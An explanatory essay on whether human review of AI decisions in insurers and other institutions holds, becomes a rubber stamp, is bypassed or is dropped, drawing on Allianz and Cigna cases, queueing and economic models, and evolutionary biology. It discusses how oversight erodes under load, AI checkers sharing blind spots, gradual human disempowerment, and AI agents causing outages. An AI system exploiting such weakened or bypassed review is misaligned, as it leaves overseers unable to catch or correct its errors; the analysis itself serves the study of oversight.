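# Human oversight in fast-adapting AI institutions: does it hold, become a formality, or get bypassed?

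## What would it mean for human oversight to become a frozen bottleneck?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign to somebody, and they judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. One common form is the human decision point, a step in a process that cannot finish until a person makes a decision. In many firms and public agencies, the steps before and after that decision now run at the speed of software, and how this will affect the human step is an open question.

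An insurance claim shows the arrangement on a small scale. When storms cut the power in Australia, households claim for spoiled food, usually for less than 500 Australian dollars. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, such a claim could take the insurer four days or more because its staff were busy with complicated claims from the same storm. In July 2025 Allianz launched Project Nemo, which uses seven AI agents to prepare these claims for a decision. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little instruction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes its core as a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and starting again. One of Nemo's agents plans the workflow and another looks after data security. Others check that the policy covers spoiled food, that the claim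 matches a weather event, and that there are no signs of fraud. A payout agent calculates the amount, and an audit agent writes a summary. A claims professional then reads the summary and decides whether to pay.

The agents get a claim to that professional in less than five minutes, but the whole claim still takes some hours or a day, so nearly all of that time falls at the human step or after it. AI is common in this industry. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 US health insurers in which 84 per cent used AI or machine learning for some part of their work.

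### Slow steps and steps that do not change

A bottleneck is the step whose capacity limits the output or speed of the whole process. Suppose five claims handlers can each decide 80 claims a day. If a storm brings 4,000 claims, they will need ten days to decide them all, and having agents prepare each file in five seconds instead of five minutes would barely shorten that time.

A frozen component stays the same while the parts around it keep changing, as the genetic code has through most of the history of life. The usual cause is entrenchment, the degree to which other parts depend on a component and would break if it changed. A signature on a claim decision becomes entrenched when a statute requires it, the appeals procedure starts from it and auditors build their records around it.

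A step can be frozen or a bottleneck without being both. Allianz's old process for handling spoiled-food claims was a bottleneck because it held customers up for days, but it wasn't frozen, since the company built a replacement in under 100 days.

The US health insurer Cigna offers the opposite case, in which a human sign-off remained but did not slow decisions. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom working with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna met that requirement with PXDX, a system then more than a decade old. Software compared each diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed the mismatches as denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. Company documents showed over 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an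 average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each file.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings. A spokesperson also said the company's denial process "is not powered by AI", according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. PXDX, as described in published accounts, is indeed little more than a lookup table, which suggests that even a simple system can reduce human review to a formality.

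Human oversight becomes a frozen bottleneck when the process still requires a person, that person really takes time over the decision, and the whole process can go no faster than that person allows.

### Four fates of a human decision point

A human review step may stay in place and still change outcomes. For example, a claims handler might read the audit agent's summary, notice that the weather agent looked up the wrong town, and pay a claim that the agents had marked for refusal. This kind of oversight is a bottleneck only if the handlers cannot keep up.

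Human oversight may instead survive as nominal review, which is still formally carried out but hardly ever changes an outcome. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, contrasts "ceremonial" sign-off with substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. It also reports repeated warnings that review turns ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or when the machine's output reads smoothly enough. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), review becomes nominal once the flow of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. Laws often don't specify which kind of review they require. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a human to sign off on the AI's proposals without defining what signing off means.

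A bypass is a new path to the same result that avoids the decision point without abolishing it. Allianz's pet insurance in Germany has one. Customers upload an invoice, software checks it against the policy, and cases the system is uncertain about go to human experts. In 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, 49.7 per cent of claims went through fully automatically. These claims never reached the experts, who kept their jobs and their authority.

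Finally, the organisation may remove the step, so that no person is involved in reaching the result. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals in which 37 per cent reported automating rejections entirely.

Within one office, oversight can hold for some cases and become a formality for others. The ICO gives the example of a recruiting tool that marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. An honest account of oversight therefore has to describe each type of case separately, because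 "a manager reviews all applications" would be true here but badly misleading.

### What an observer would measure

Three quantities do most of the work of telling the fates apart.

| Fate | Share of cases that reach a person | Time per case | Share of decisions the person changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and changes outcomes | All, or all of an agreed type | Enough to read the file | In keeping with the machine's error rate |
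| Nominal review | All | Often seconds | Close to zero |
| Bypassed | Falling | Possibly ample | Possibly high |
| Removed | None | None | None |

Bypass is the easiest outcome to miss. If software decides the simple claims and sends only the doubtful ones to reviewers, the reviewers will spend longer on each file and overturn more of its proposals. Both changes look like signs of careful oversight, even as people decide a shrinking share of claims. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, makes the point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent the reviewers are. Its experiment tested only how outputs were routed, so it gives no evidence on how well people judge the ones they receive.

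A low override rate is ambiguous in another way, because the reviewer may be inattentive or the machine may be right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI models that write, defend and test software, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. If the agents get three claims in a hundred wrong and the handlers change none of 10,000, about 300 errors have gone through under a human signature. The paper also recommends planting files with known faults to count how many the reviewers catch, and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The measures in the ICO's audit toolkit, *Human review*, are more modest: a log of overrides with the reasons for them, and caseloads that a reviewer can manage.

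Planted faults test whether reviewers disagree with the machine when they should, while a log records only the times they did. That matters if the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* is right that reviewers lose the skill to spot errors once the AI does the work that used to keep them in practice. Such reviewers could miss every error even if they were conscientious and took their time.

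What all these indicators try to capture is human influence, the extent to which outcomes would differ if the people involved decided differently. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, worked out a formal measure of the human share in outcomes, with autonomous weapons as their example. In its simplest form it is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

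where Z is the outcome, Y is the machine's classification and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The denominator is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows what the machine recommended. The numerator is what remains afterwards, and in the model only the human can account for it. Say the agents recommend refusing one claim in five. A reviewer who always agrees with them scores 0. One who reverses one recommendation in a hundred, refusals and payments alike, scores about 0.11, and one who reverses one in twenty scores about 0.37.

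Douer and Meyer found that the human share is often low even where the person has the final word, because a sensible operator who works beside a much more accurate machine will mostly go along with it. They concluded that a general policy of keeping "humans in the loop" gives a designer very little information. However, their measure captures how much difference the person makes, not whether that difference is good, so a reviewer who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score a perfect 1. The measure needs to be paired with an error count.

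### Approving, monitoring and setting the rules

The human overseer discussed so far approves individual cases, and nothing happens until that person agrees. Engineers call this "human in the loop", and legislators tend to try it first. Illinois, according to KFF, allows only a "clinical peer" to refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary. *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials* (Santiago, 2026) describes a bill that would forbid insurers to let AI make the final decision to deny home, car and flood claims, with penalties of up to 5,000 dollars per violation.

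Under monitoring with the power to interrupt ("human on the loop"), an action goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Douer and Meyer point out that in their model this differs from prior approval only in whether the person has to act for the machine's proposal to take effect. That difference is large in a busy office, because claims pile up and customers complain when an approver falls behind, whereas nobody may notice the claims that go through when a monitor does. German pet claims have moved some way towards monitoring. The payout is automatic, and Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers* describes staff who check samples and can overrule the AI. Connecticut's insurance regulator has also turned to monitoring, with a December 2026 proposal that insurers test their AI continually and maintain mechanisms to halt unauthorised actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing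 of AI in underwriting and claims*).

People can also set rules in advance for what the software may pay, what it may refuse and what it must pass on. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight a little differently, into three layers. The "real-time" layer covers both halting a system and correcting single outputs, the "systemic" layer covers redesign and retraining based on aggregate data, and the "compliance" layer covers enforcing laws and contracts. They think effective oversight often needs all three.

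People can keep setting the rules even after they stop exercising judgement over individual cases. In 2014, Cigna officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. Until then, the company had paid every claim for the test without review. The officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna made it. People decided on that change, but if the former employees ProPublica interviewed are right, the doctors who signed the resulting denials used no medical judgement.

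The ICO holds that, under UK data protection law, designing and configuring a system does not count as meaningful involvement in a decision, because it happens long before any particular person's case comes up and cannot change the result in that case. One denial made through Cigna's PXDX system shows what is lost without human involvement in the individual case. Cigna refused to pay for a 350-dollar blood test that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, had for vitamin D deficiency, even though the test had confirmed the deficiency. Cigna upheld its refusal on appeal, and only an outside doctor who read the medical record, seven months after the test, found the test justified. Cigna expected about 5 per cent of patients to appeal such denials.

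### Why the question divides people

Some people fear that slow human review will hold back institutions that could serve everyone better. A family waits days for a payment that software could prepare in minutes, and somebody has to pay for each extra reviewer. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PXDX, told ProPublica that manually reviewing every denial would add to medicine's administrative costs. In *What is ADM?*, the ICO credits automated decisions with greater speed and consistency, and with helping small firms grow. Others fear that institutions will stop depending on human judgement altogether. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to run them, and that this protection weakens as AI replaces those people. For people with that worry, a process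 that has to wait for a reviewer is one place where the institution still needs a human. The same person can hold both views about different decisions. They might see no reason for a professional to approve 250 dollars for the contents of a fridge, but want a doctor to open the file before an insurer refuses to pay for a patient's care.

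## What does a slow human decision cost when everything around it speeds up?

A review takes a reviewer's time and delays the case, often for far longer than the review lasts. In return, it prevents some of the harm that errors would have caused. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how this tradeoff changes when the machine work around the review gets faster.

### Elapsed time

A ten-hour job might consist of nine hours of machine work and one hour of human review. If the machine work becomes 100 times faster, it takes a little over five minutes, and the whole job takes 1.09 hours. Review's share of the total time rises from 10 per cent to 92 per cent. Making the machine work another 100 times faster would save only about five more minutes, and the job would still take at least an hour because of the review.

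The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / N)

where f is the share of the original time that gets faster and N is how many times faster it gets. With f = 0.9 and N = 100 the job runs 9.2 times faster, and the ceiling is 1/(1 − f), or ten times. Amdahl (1967) had in mind computers that split their work among many processors. About 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs went on "housekeeping" that seemed to have to run in sequence. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on the parallel part was wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

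Faster machines also make it more tempting to shorten the review. Cutting it to half an hour would have shortened the original job by 5 per cent. After the speed-up, the review takes no longer than before, but the same cut shortens the job by 46 per cent.

One objection to Amdahl's law is that people with faster machines often take on bigger jobs. A research team could use its nine hours of machine time to do work that used to take 900, and still spend one hour deciding whether to publish the result. The human hour then slows the work very little. But this requires one decision to cover the whole job, and with insurance claims, 100 times as many cases bring 100 times as many decisions.

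### Waiting in line

Amdahl's law leaves out the time a case waits while the reviewer is busy with other cases. In the simplest queue model, cases arrive at random at an average rate of a per hour, and one reviewer can handle an average of m per hour, some quickly and some slowly. The average time from a case's arrival to the decision is then 1/(m − a) hours. For a reviewer who can handle ten cases an hour, this time is as follows.

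| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours |
| 10 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

The review takes six minutes on average in every row. Going from 8 to 9.5 cases an hour adds 19 per cent to the work but quadruples the delay, because a reviewer who is busy 95 per cent of the time has only three spare minutes an hour to catch up after several cases arrive together. At 12 cases an hour, the backlog grows by 80 cases every 40-hour week.

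*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula in which the delay also depends on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average delay at 9.5 cases an hour would fall from two hours to just over one. Standard forms and checklists can therefore shorten the delay, but it still rises steeply as the reviewer approaches full load.

The variation matters because AI can increase it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrative example, a person needs an hour to do a task by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but the person misses an error in 15 per cent of drafts, and those later need a long repair. The average time per task, including repairs, falls to 51 minutes. But with one task arriving every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes before work on a task starts, compared with 33 minutes when people work by hand,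 so the total time per task is unchanged. AI helps much more when the office is close to overload. With nine tasks arriving every ten hours, the wait falls from about five hours to about three.

For an office that can't keep up at all, AI brings relief only if checking plus expected repairs takes less human time than doing the work by hand. How fast the AI drafts doesn't affect whether this condition is met. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Lee Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, reported from inside one team that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

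### What an institution can do about the queue

Suppose 15 cases an hour now reach the reviewer who can handle ten. The institution has six obvious responses, and they affect the human decision in different ways.

| Response | In this example | Likely fate of the human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hire | A second reviewer raises capacity to 20 an hour | Stays and changes outcomes, until arrivals approach 20 |
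| Spend less time per case | Under four minutes each instead of six | Drifts towards nominal review |
| Sample | The reviewer reads a random half | Bypassed for the unread half |
| Raise the threshold for review | The reviewer reads the half that looks riskiest | Bypassed for cases that look safe |
| Automate the reviewer | Software checks all 15 | Removed, or nominal if a person countersigns |
| Drop the step | Nobody checks | Removed |

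Hiring more reviewers preserves the most human influence, but it delays overload less than one might expect. *Flow-by-Flow* treats the reviewers' load as the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs. If that load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95 per cent cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth is more effective, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. A patent office could do that by capping applications per person, but an insurer can hardly cap the claims after a storm.

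Firms may also find fewer reviewers to hire. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that experts learn their trade by doing routine work, so a firm that gives that work to AI stops training its future reviewers.

Spending less time on each case is easier to arrange, and its effects are harder to see. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. With less time, they search less, grant more applications, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing the people watching them. Reviewers who face one approval request after another start to approve by reflex, and this can go on long before a failure reveals it.

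Reading a random sample of files gives up control over the unread ones but can still reveal what is going wrong. If the agents have a fault that affects three files in a hundred, and a reviewer notices it in half of the affected files they read, then reading 100 random files gives a 78 per cent chance of noticing it at least once. A reviewer who reads only the risky-looking files learns nothing about errors in the files that looked safe, so a sensible office would probably read some of the risky-looking files and some chosen at random.

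Automating the reviewer removes the queue, but Catalini and colleagues point out that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. Two checkers that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same errors.

Firms may automate a review even where people do it better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps and finds that the cheapest arrangement can give AI a step that people do better, if it is part of a longer run of AI steps. A plausible reason is that a person in the middle has to pick up the file, understand it and hand it back. The paper's data fit the model, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. A human decision between two automated stages is therefore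 more likely to be automated than the same decision at the start or end of the process.

### Why a scarce step pays well and attracts replacements

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, studied production in which a mistake at any step can ruin the product. The name comes from the component whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each worker has a quality q, the share of the product's value that survives that worker's step on average, and expected output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together:

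output ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Within one such chain, a firm cannot make up for a poor worker by adding a second poor worker.

Suppose a process has ten steps, the last of which is human review, and each has a quality of 0.9. If the qualities multiply, the process delivers 35 per cent of its potential value, and improving the review to 0.99 would add 3.5 percentage points. If AI raises the other nine steps to 0.99, the process delivers 82 per cent, and the same improvement in review adds 8.2 points. The firm then has reason to pay more than twice as much as before for a better reviewer, but also for software that does the reviewer's job better.

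The effect is strongest late in the process. In a sequential version of the model, Kremer found that the best workers end up in the last stages, since a mistake there destroys the most work. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. A final sign-off is similar because it also comes after most of the work is done.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When machines take over some tasks, the worker can concentrate on the rest, and labour income can rise as long as some tasks remain. But automating one task changes the return on automating the others, so firms may automate several at once. A reviewer whose pay has been rising could therefore lose the whole job in one step.

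How far scarcity raises the value of a task depends on whether more of something else can make up for it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks "weak links" when it cannot, and describe output from two tasks by

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace the other. When σ is below 1, the scarcer task limits total output. Suppose the tasks are preparing files and reviewing them, the amounts are equal at first, and AI then multiplies the preparing by 100. With σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, output rises by only about 35 per cent, and the share of income that goes to reviewing rises from half to nearly all. With σ = 2, output rises thirtyfold and reviewing's share falls to 9 per cent.

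The case for a low value rests partly on studies of how well machines replace labour across whole economies, which mostly find elasticities below 1. The share of US business income that goes to computers also points to a low value. It has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent since 2000 despite a huge increase in computing power, as one would expect if extra computing is of limited use without more of everything else.

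Jones and Tonetti also model substitution between people and machines within a single task, and they assume it is perfect. A firm switches to machines as soon as they do the task more cheaply. Reviewers in the example above can therefore command nearly all the income only while no machine can do the reviewing, or while the law forbids machines to do it.

Estimates of how long that could last vary enormously. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth reaches just 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues historical patterns. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth explodes around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. These dates deserve little weight, because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking an AI research tool, a step they call "heroic". In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of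 the gap between economists' forecasts and AI researchers' to disagreement over weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses a decision as the example of a lasting weak link: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to choose which matrix to invert.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers the end of this process, when AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing (or else become infinitely valuable), and supplementary work, which doesn't have to expand. In this model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated because a fixed supply of human labour can't keep pace with everything else. People with the last scarce skill earn a premium until machines can do their final task. After that, their pay cannot exceed the cost of the computing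 needed to replace them.

Restrepo tentatively classes decision making as a bottleneck and judicial work as supplementary. If that classification is right, society could keep human judges indefinitely without holding back growth. But a law requiring a human signature on every transaction would have the same effect in the model as if automating the signature took infinite computing power. Either output would stop growing, or the value of one more signature would rise without limit, along with the reward for getting around the law.

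### When a review pays for itself

So far the reviewer has appeared mainly as a source of delay. Reviewing a case is worth the cost if

p × d × K > c

where p is the chance that the machine's proposal is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects the error, K is the loss if it goes through, and c is the cost of the review. The break-even error rate is c/(dK).

Suppose a six-minute review of a 250-dollar claim for spoiled food costs an insurer 6 dollars, and an error costs the full 250. If reviewers catch half of the errors (only a test can establish the real figure), review pays when the agents are wrong more than 4.8 per cent of the time. If they are wrong 3 per cent of the time, the insurer spends 6 dollars to prevent an average loss of 3.75. For a medical decision where an error costs 20,000 dollars and a half-hour review by a doctor costs 100, the break-even error rate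 is 1 per cent at the same catch rate. If the agents are wrong 3 per cent of the time, each review prevents 300 dollars of harm on average.

Reviewers also overturn some correct proposals, which the simple formula leaves out. Suppose any wrong outcome costs 1,000 dollars. At the same error and catch rates, review prevents an average loss of 15 dollars per case. If the reviewer wrongly reverses one in a hundred correct proposals, those reversals cost an average of 9.70 dollars per case. That leaves a benefit of 5.30 dollars, which is less than the 6 dollars the review costs.

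The cost of a review, c, should also include delay, which can cost more than the reviewer's wages when the office is busy. In the simple queue, each extra case adds m/(m − a)² hours of delay across all cases. For the reviewer who can handle ten cases an hour, that is 2.5 hours when eight arrive each hour and 40 hours when 9.5 arrive. If each hour of delay costs a dollar, the full cost of a review rises from 8.50 to 46 dollars. If an error costs 1,000 dollars and the reviewer catches half of errors, the error rate at which review breaks even rises from 1.7 to 9.2 per cent.

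Bartolucci and Vivo derive a similar rule for reviewers who choose how long to look. Such reviewers should open a draft only if its apparent risk of error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the cost of their time, including the delay to other cases, and κ is how quickly review removes the risk. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from 11 to 33 per cent. Reviewers then approve drafts with a nearly one-in-three chance of error without opening them. Under the model's assumptions, this is the best use of their time, not a result of laziness or bias.

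More accurate machines make reviewing any single case less worthwhile, even when the total number of errors grows. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the number of undetected errors as Vp(1 − d), where V is the number of cases, p is the error rate and d is the share of errors that review catches. An office that reviews 1,000 cases with a 3 per cent error rate, and catches half the errors, lets 15 through. Suppose AI cuts the error rate to 0.3 per cent and the office handles 100,000 cases. At 1,000 dollars an error, a 6-dollar review prevents only 1.50 dollars of loss, so the office stops reviewing and all 300 errors get through. Each person's risk has fallen from 1.5 to 0.3 per cent, which is surely an improvement for small claims. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that the total is what counts when errors do severe or irreversible harm.

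The answer also depends on who bears the loss from a wrong decision. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a blood test leaves the patient with the bill and loses nothing unless the patient appeals, and Cigna expected few patients to appeal. So a review that is well worth its cost to patients can look like pure expense to the company. Catalini and colleagues expect this gap to widen, as the cost of automating work falls much faster than the cost of checking it, and firms that deploy unchecked AI keep the gains while others share the risk.

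A firm may put a human step back when the firm itself suffers. According to the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, Amazon began requiring senior engineers to sign off on junior engineers' AI-assisted changes after AI agents caused a jump in outages at its retail business.

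## Why do some parts of an evolving system stop changing while others keep adapting?

A firm may keep a review that is no longer worth the effort if removing it would break something else. The genetic code, which almost every organism uses to read its genes, is an extreme case of this. According to *What Froze the Genetic Code?* (Ribas de Pouplana, Torres and Rafels-Ybern, 2017), the code has stayed mostly the same for over three billion years, although the organisms that use it now range from bacteria to whales.

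### What counts as evolvability

Evolvability is the capacity of a system to produce heritable variation that selection can use, though biologists have also used the word in other ways. *Early usage and meaning of evolvability* (Crother and Murray, 2019) traced it to the Scottish naturalist J. Arthur Thomson, who listed it in 1931 among nine characteristics of living things and meant only that they can evolve. Later authors used it to mean how fast or how well they evolve. Some measure it by the genetic variation a population already contains, and others by the population's ability to generate more. A population of clones would score zero on the first measure but might score well on the second.

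Kirschner (2013), in *Beyond Darwin*, considers the quality of variation as well as its amount. Random changes to a machine usually do nothing or break it, whereas an organism often survives them and is sometimes better off. Toman and Flegr (2018), in *A Virtue Made of Necessity*, distinguish the ability to make small adjustments from the ability to produce major innovations. A system can be good at small adjustments but poor at major innovations, like an insurer that changes its prices every night but cannot replace the database that holds its policies.

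### The frozen accident

Cells read genes three letters at a time. Each triplet, called a codon, stands either for one of the 20 amino acids that link together to form proteins or for "stop". There are 64 codons, so most amino acids have more than one. Small molecules called transfer RNAs match codons to amino acids, recognising the codon at one end and carrying the amino acid at the other.

If a mutation made one codon deliver a different amino acid, every protein whose gene contains that codon could change at once. In *The Origin of the Genetic Code*, Crick (1968) proposed that the code no longer changes because so many finely tuned proteins depend on it that almost any alteration would kill the organism or put it at a severe disadvantage. He called this the "frozen accident" theory because the original pairing of codons with amino acids could have been due to chance. The main alternative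 at the time was that each amino acid fit its own codons chemically.

The genetic code must have been easier to change at first. In Crick's reconstruction, early organisms used only a few amino acids and made a few crude proteins. A new amino acid could take over some codons if it helped one protein more than it harmed the others. As organisms made more proteins, and more sophisticated ones, adding an amino acid did more damage, until no more could be added. Crick admitted that the theory was "too accommodating", since it could loosely explain almost anything.

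This kind of freezing can set in quickly as more parts come to depend on a component. If a change to the component has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking each part that depends on it, the chance that it breaks none of n such parts is 0.99ⁿ.

| Dependent parts | Chance that a change breaks nothing | Average number of tries to find a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 69 | 50% | 2 |
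| 100 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 152 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | about 23,000 |

The component itself is the same in every row. It freezes only because more parts have come to depend on it.

How tightly those parts depend on it matters as much as how many there are. If the chance of breaking each one is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, a change has a 61 per cent chance of breaking none of the 500. These figures assume that the parts break independently. If the same flaw would break all of them or none, the chance of harm stays at 1 per cent however many there are. A change that breaks something can still be worthwhile if its benefits are large enough, but with 500 dependents and a 1 per cent chance of breaking each, it breaks five on average.

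The philosopher William Wimsatt, who wrote about the idea with Jeffrey Schank in the 1980s, calls it generative entrenchment. "Generative" refers to development. A feature that appears early in an embryo shapes much of what comes later, so changing it tends to do more damage. Toman and Flegr draw on this work when they describe the traits that are hardest to change. The genes behind these traits, such as those that set up the axes of an animal's body, tend to be old, to act early and to serve several processes at once.

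A component can stop changing without being the best one available, as the genetic code shows. *Frozen Accident Pushing 50* (Koonin, 2017) reports that fewer than one in a million random codes would limit the damage from errors as well as the real one does. But there are more than 10⁸⁴ possible codes, so billions would do better. Some biologists think selection shaped the code to limit this damage, but test-tube experiments with artificial codes in *Experimental verification of the error minimization theory using non-standard genetic codes* (Miyachi and Ichihashi, 2026) did not support that theory.

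Koonin adds that the genetic code also stays the same because microbes pick up useful genes from one another, and a microbe with its own code would misread them. In a simulation by Vetsigian, Woese and Goldenfeld, codes diversified when organisms could not exchange genes, but only a few codes survived when they could. A component can therefore be hard to change because outsiders rely on it, even if everything inside the organism could adjust to a change.

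### Stable parts that make other changes easier

The cell biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart noticed that some of the most rigid parts of organisms help the rest vary. They call these parts conserved core processes, which include the ways cells signal to one another and grow bone, muscle and blood vessels.

Kirschner's example is the beaks of Darwin's finches. When the biologist Clifford Tabin gave developing birds extra BMP4, a protein that signals bone to grow, they grew bigger beaks that worked, and their heads changed shape to match. Darwin had thought that a beak could change only in very small steps, because its two halves have to fit each other as well as the skull and muscles. But the growth process already coordinates these parts in every chick, so a mutation only has to alter the strength of one signal, and many different mutations can do that.

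Biologists call this kind of connection weak linkage. The signal carries almost no instructions and triggers a response that the core process already has ready. *Design principles of ciliary signaling* (Ott and Lippincott-Schwartz, 2025) reviews the tiny antennae on cells and describes a general principle that useful freedom in one place depends on constraints in another. Similarly, double-entry bookkeeping lets a bank launch a new kind of account without inventing new accounting.

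It is not obvious how selection in the present could favour an ability to cope with the future. Kirschner suggests that the ability may be a by-product of the flexibility bodies need during their lifetimes. Alternatively, lineages that varied well may have been the ones that spread after mass extinctions.

In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) simulated the evolution of small logic circuits to compute a target function. In some runs the target never changed. In others it switched every 20 generations between functions made from the same building blocks in different combinations. Circuits evolved with changing targets could often adapt to a switch within a single generation, with one or two mutations. Circuits evolved towards a fixed target took about a dozen times as many generations. But when the new target was a random function, unrelated to any earlier target, the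 circuits with the varied history were no faster and sometimes slower. A stable core seems to help with new combinations of familiar problems, but may not help with an unfamiliar one.

A shared core is also a weakness. Ott and Lippincott-Schwartz describe how many kinds of signal pass through the same machinery in a cell's antenna, so rare mutations in its most essential parts cause disease in several organs at once, including the kidneys, eyes and heart.

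### How narrow cores form

Networks with a shared core often have many inputs, a few components in the middle and many outputs, like a bow-tie or an hourglass. In an electricity grid, for example, a single standard of voltage and frequency connects sources such as coal, oil and sunlight to every kind of appliance.

Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of bow-tie architectures in biology*, asked when such a waist evolves without a designer. They represented a network as a chain of matrices, each giving the strength of the connections from one layer to the next. The product of the matrices is what the whole network does to its inputs, and selection favoured networks whose product came close to a goal matrix G:

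A⁽ᴸ⁾ × … × A⁽²⁾ × A⁽¹⁾ ≈ G

Narrow waists evolved reliably under two conditions. First, the goal, G, must have deficient rank, meaning that the outputs depend on fewer independent features than there are inputs. If three outputs are all multiples of the same weighted sum, one component in the middle can carry all the information for them. Second, mutations must multiply the strength of a connection instead of adding to it, which tends to make unneeded connections fade. When both conditions held, the waist was as narrow as the goal allowed in about 80 per cent of runs. With additive mutations, 94 to 97 per cent of runs ended with a wider waist than necessary. Goals of full rank never produced a waist.

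By the same logic, a human approval can be the waist of a process only if the later steps need little information from the earlier ones. A yes or no is enough to release a payment for spoiled food, but not to plan a patient's treatment.

Friedlander and colleagues explain why a core is narrow. Siyari, Dilkina and Dovrolis (2018), in *Emergence and Evolution of Hierarchical Structure in Complex Systems*, also tested whether it lasts. Their model builds 100 long strings of symbols out of shorter strings that several of them share, much as a software firm builds its products from common modules. In each of 5,000 rounds, ten new strings replace the ten oldest. The new ones are recombinations of existing strings with a small mutation. If a candidate costs no more to build than its parents did, it gets in. Otherwise its chance is

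p = e^(−β(R − 1))

where R is its cost relative to its parents and β is the strength of selection. A candidate that costs 20 per cent more has an 82 per cent chance under the weak selection in the model (β = 1) and a 9 per cent chance under the strong selection (β = 12).

Strong selection produced a small core of long, heavily reused strings. The most important of these spent 58.5 per cent of the simulation in stretches of at least 100 rounds with almost no change, compared with 9.5 per cent under weak selection. New strings took about half as much effort to build as they did without selection, but the model rejected about 80 per cent of candidates because they fitted too poorly with the existing parts.

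The cores eventually changed, and the most important string was often completely different from one stable period to another. When Siyari and colleagues redesigned the hierarchy from scratch for the same set of strings, the new version usually had a very different core. Yet the hierarchy that had grown step by step scored only about 30 per cent higher on the model's measure of cost. As with Crick's accident, the content of the core depended a lot on history.

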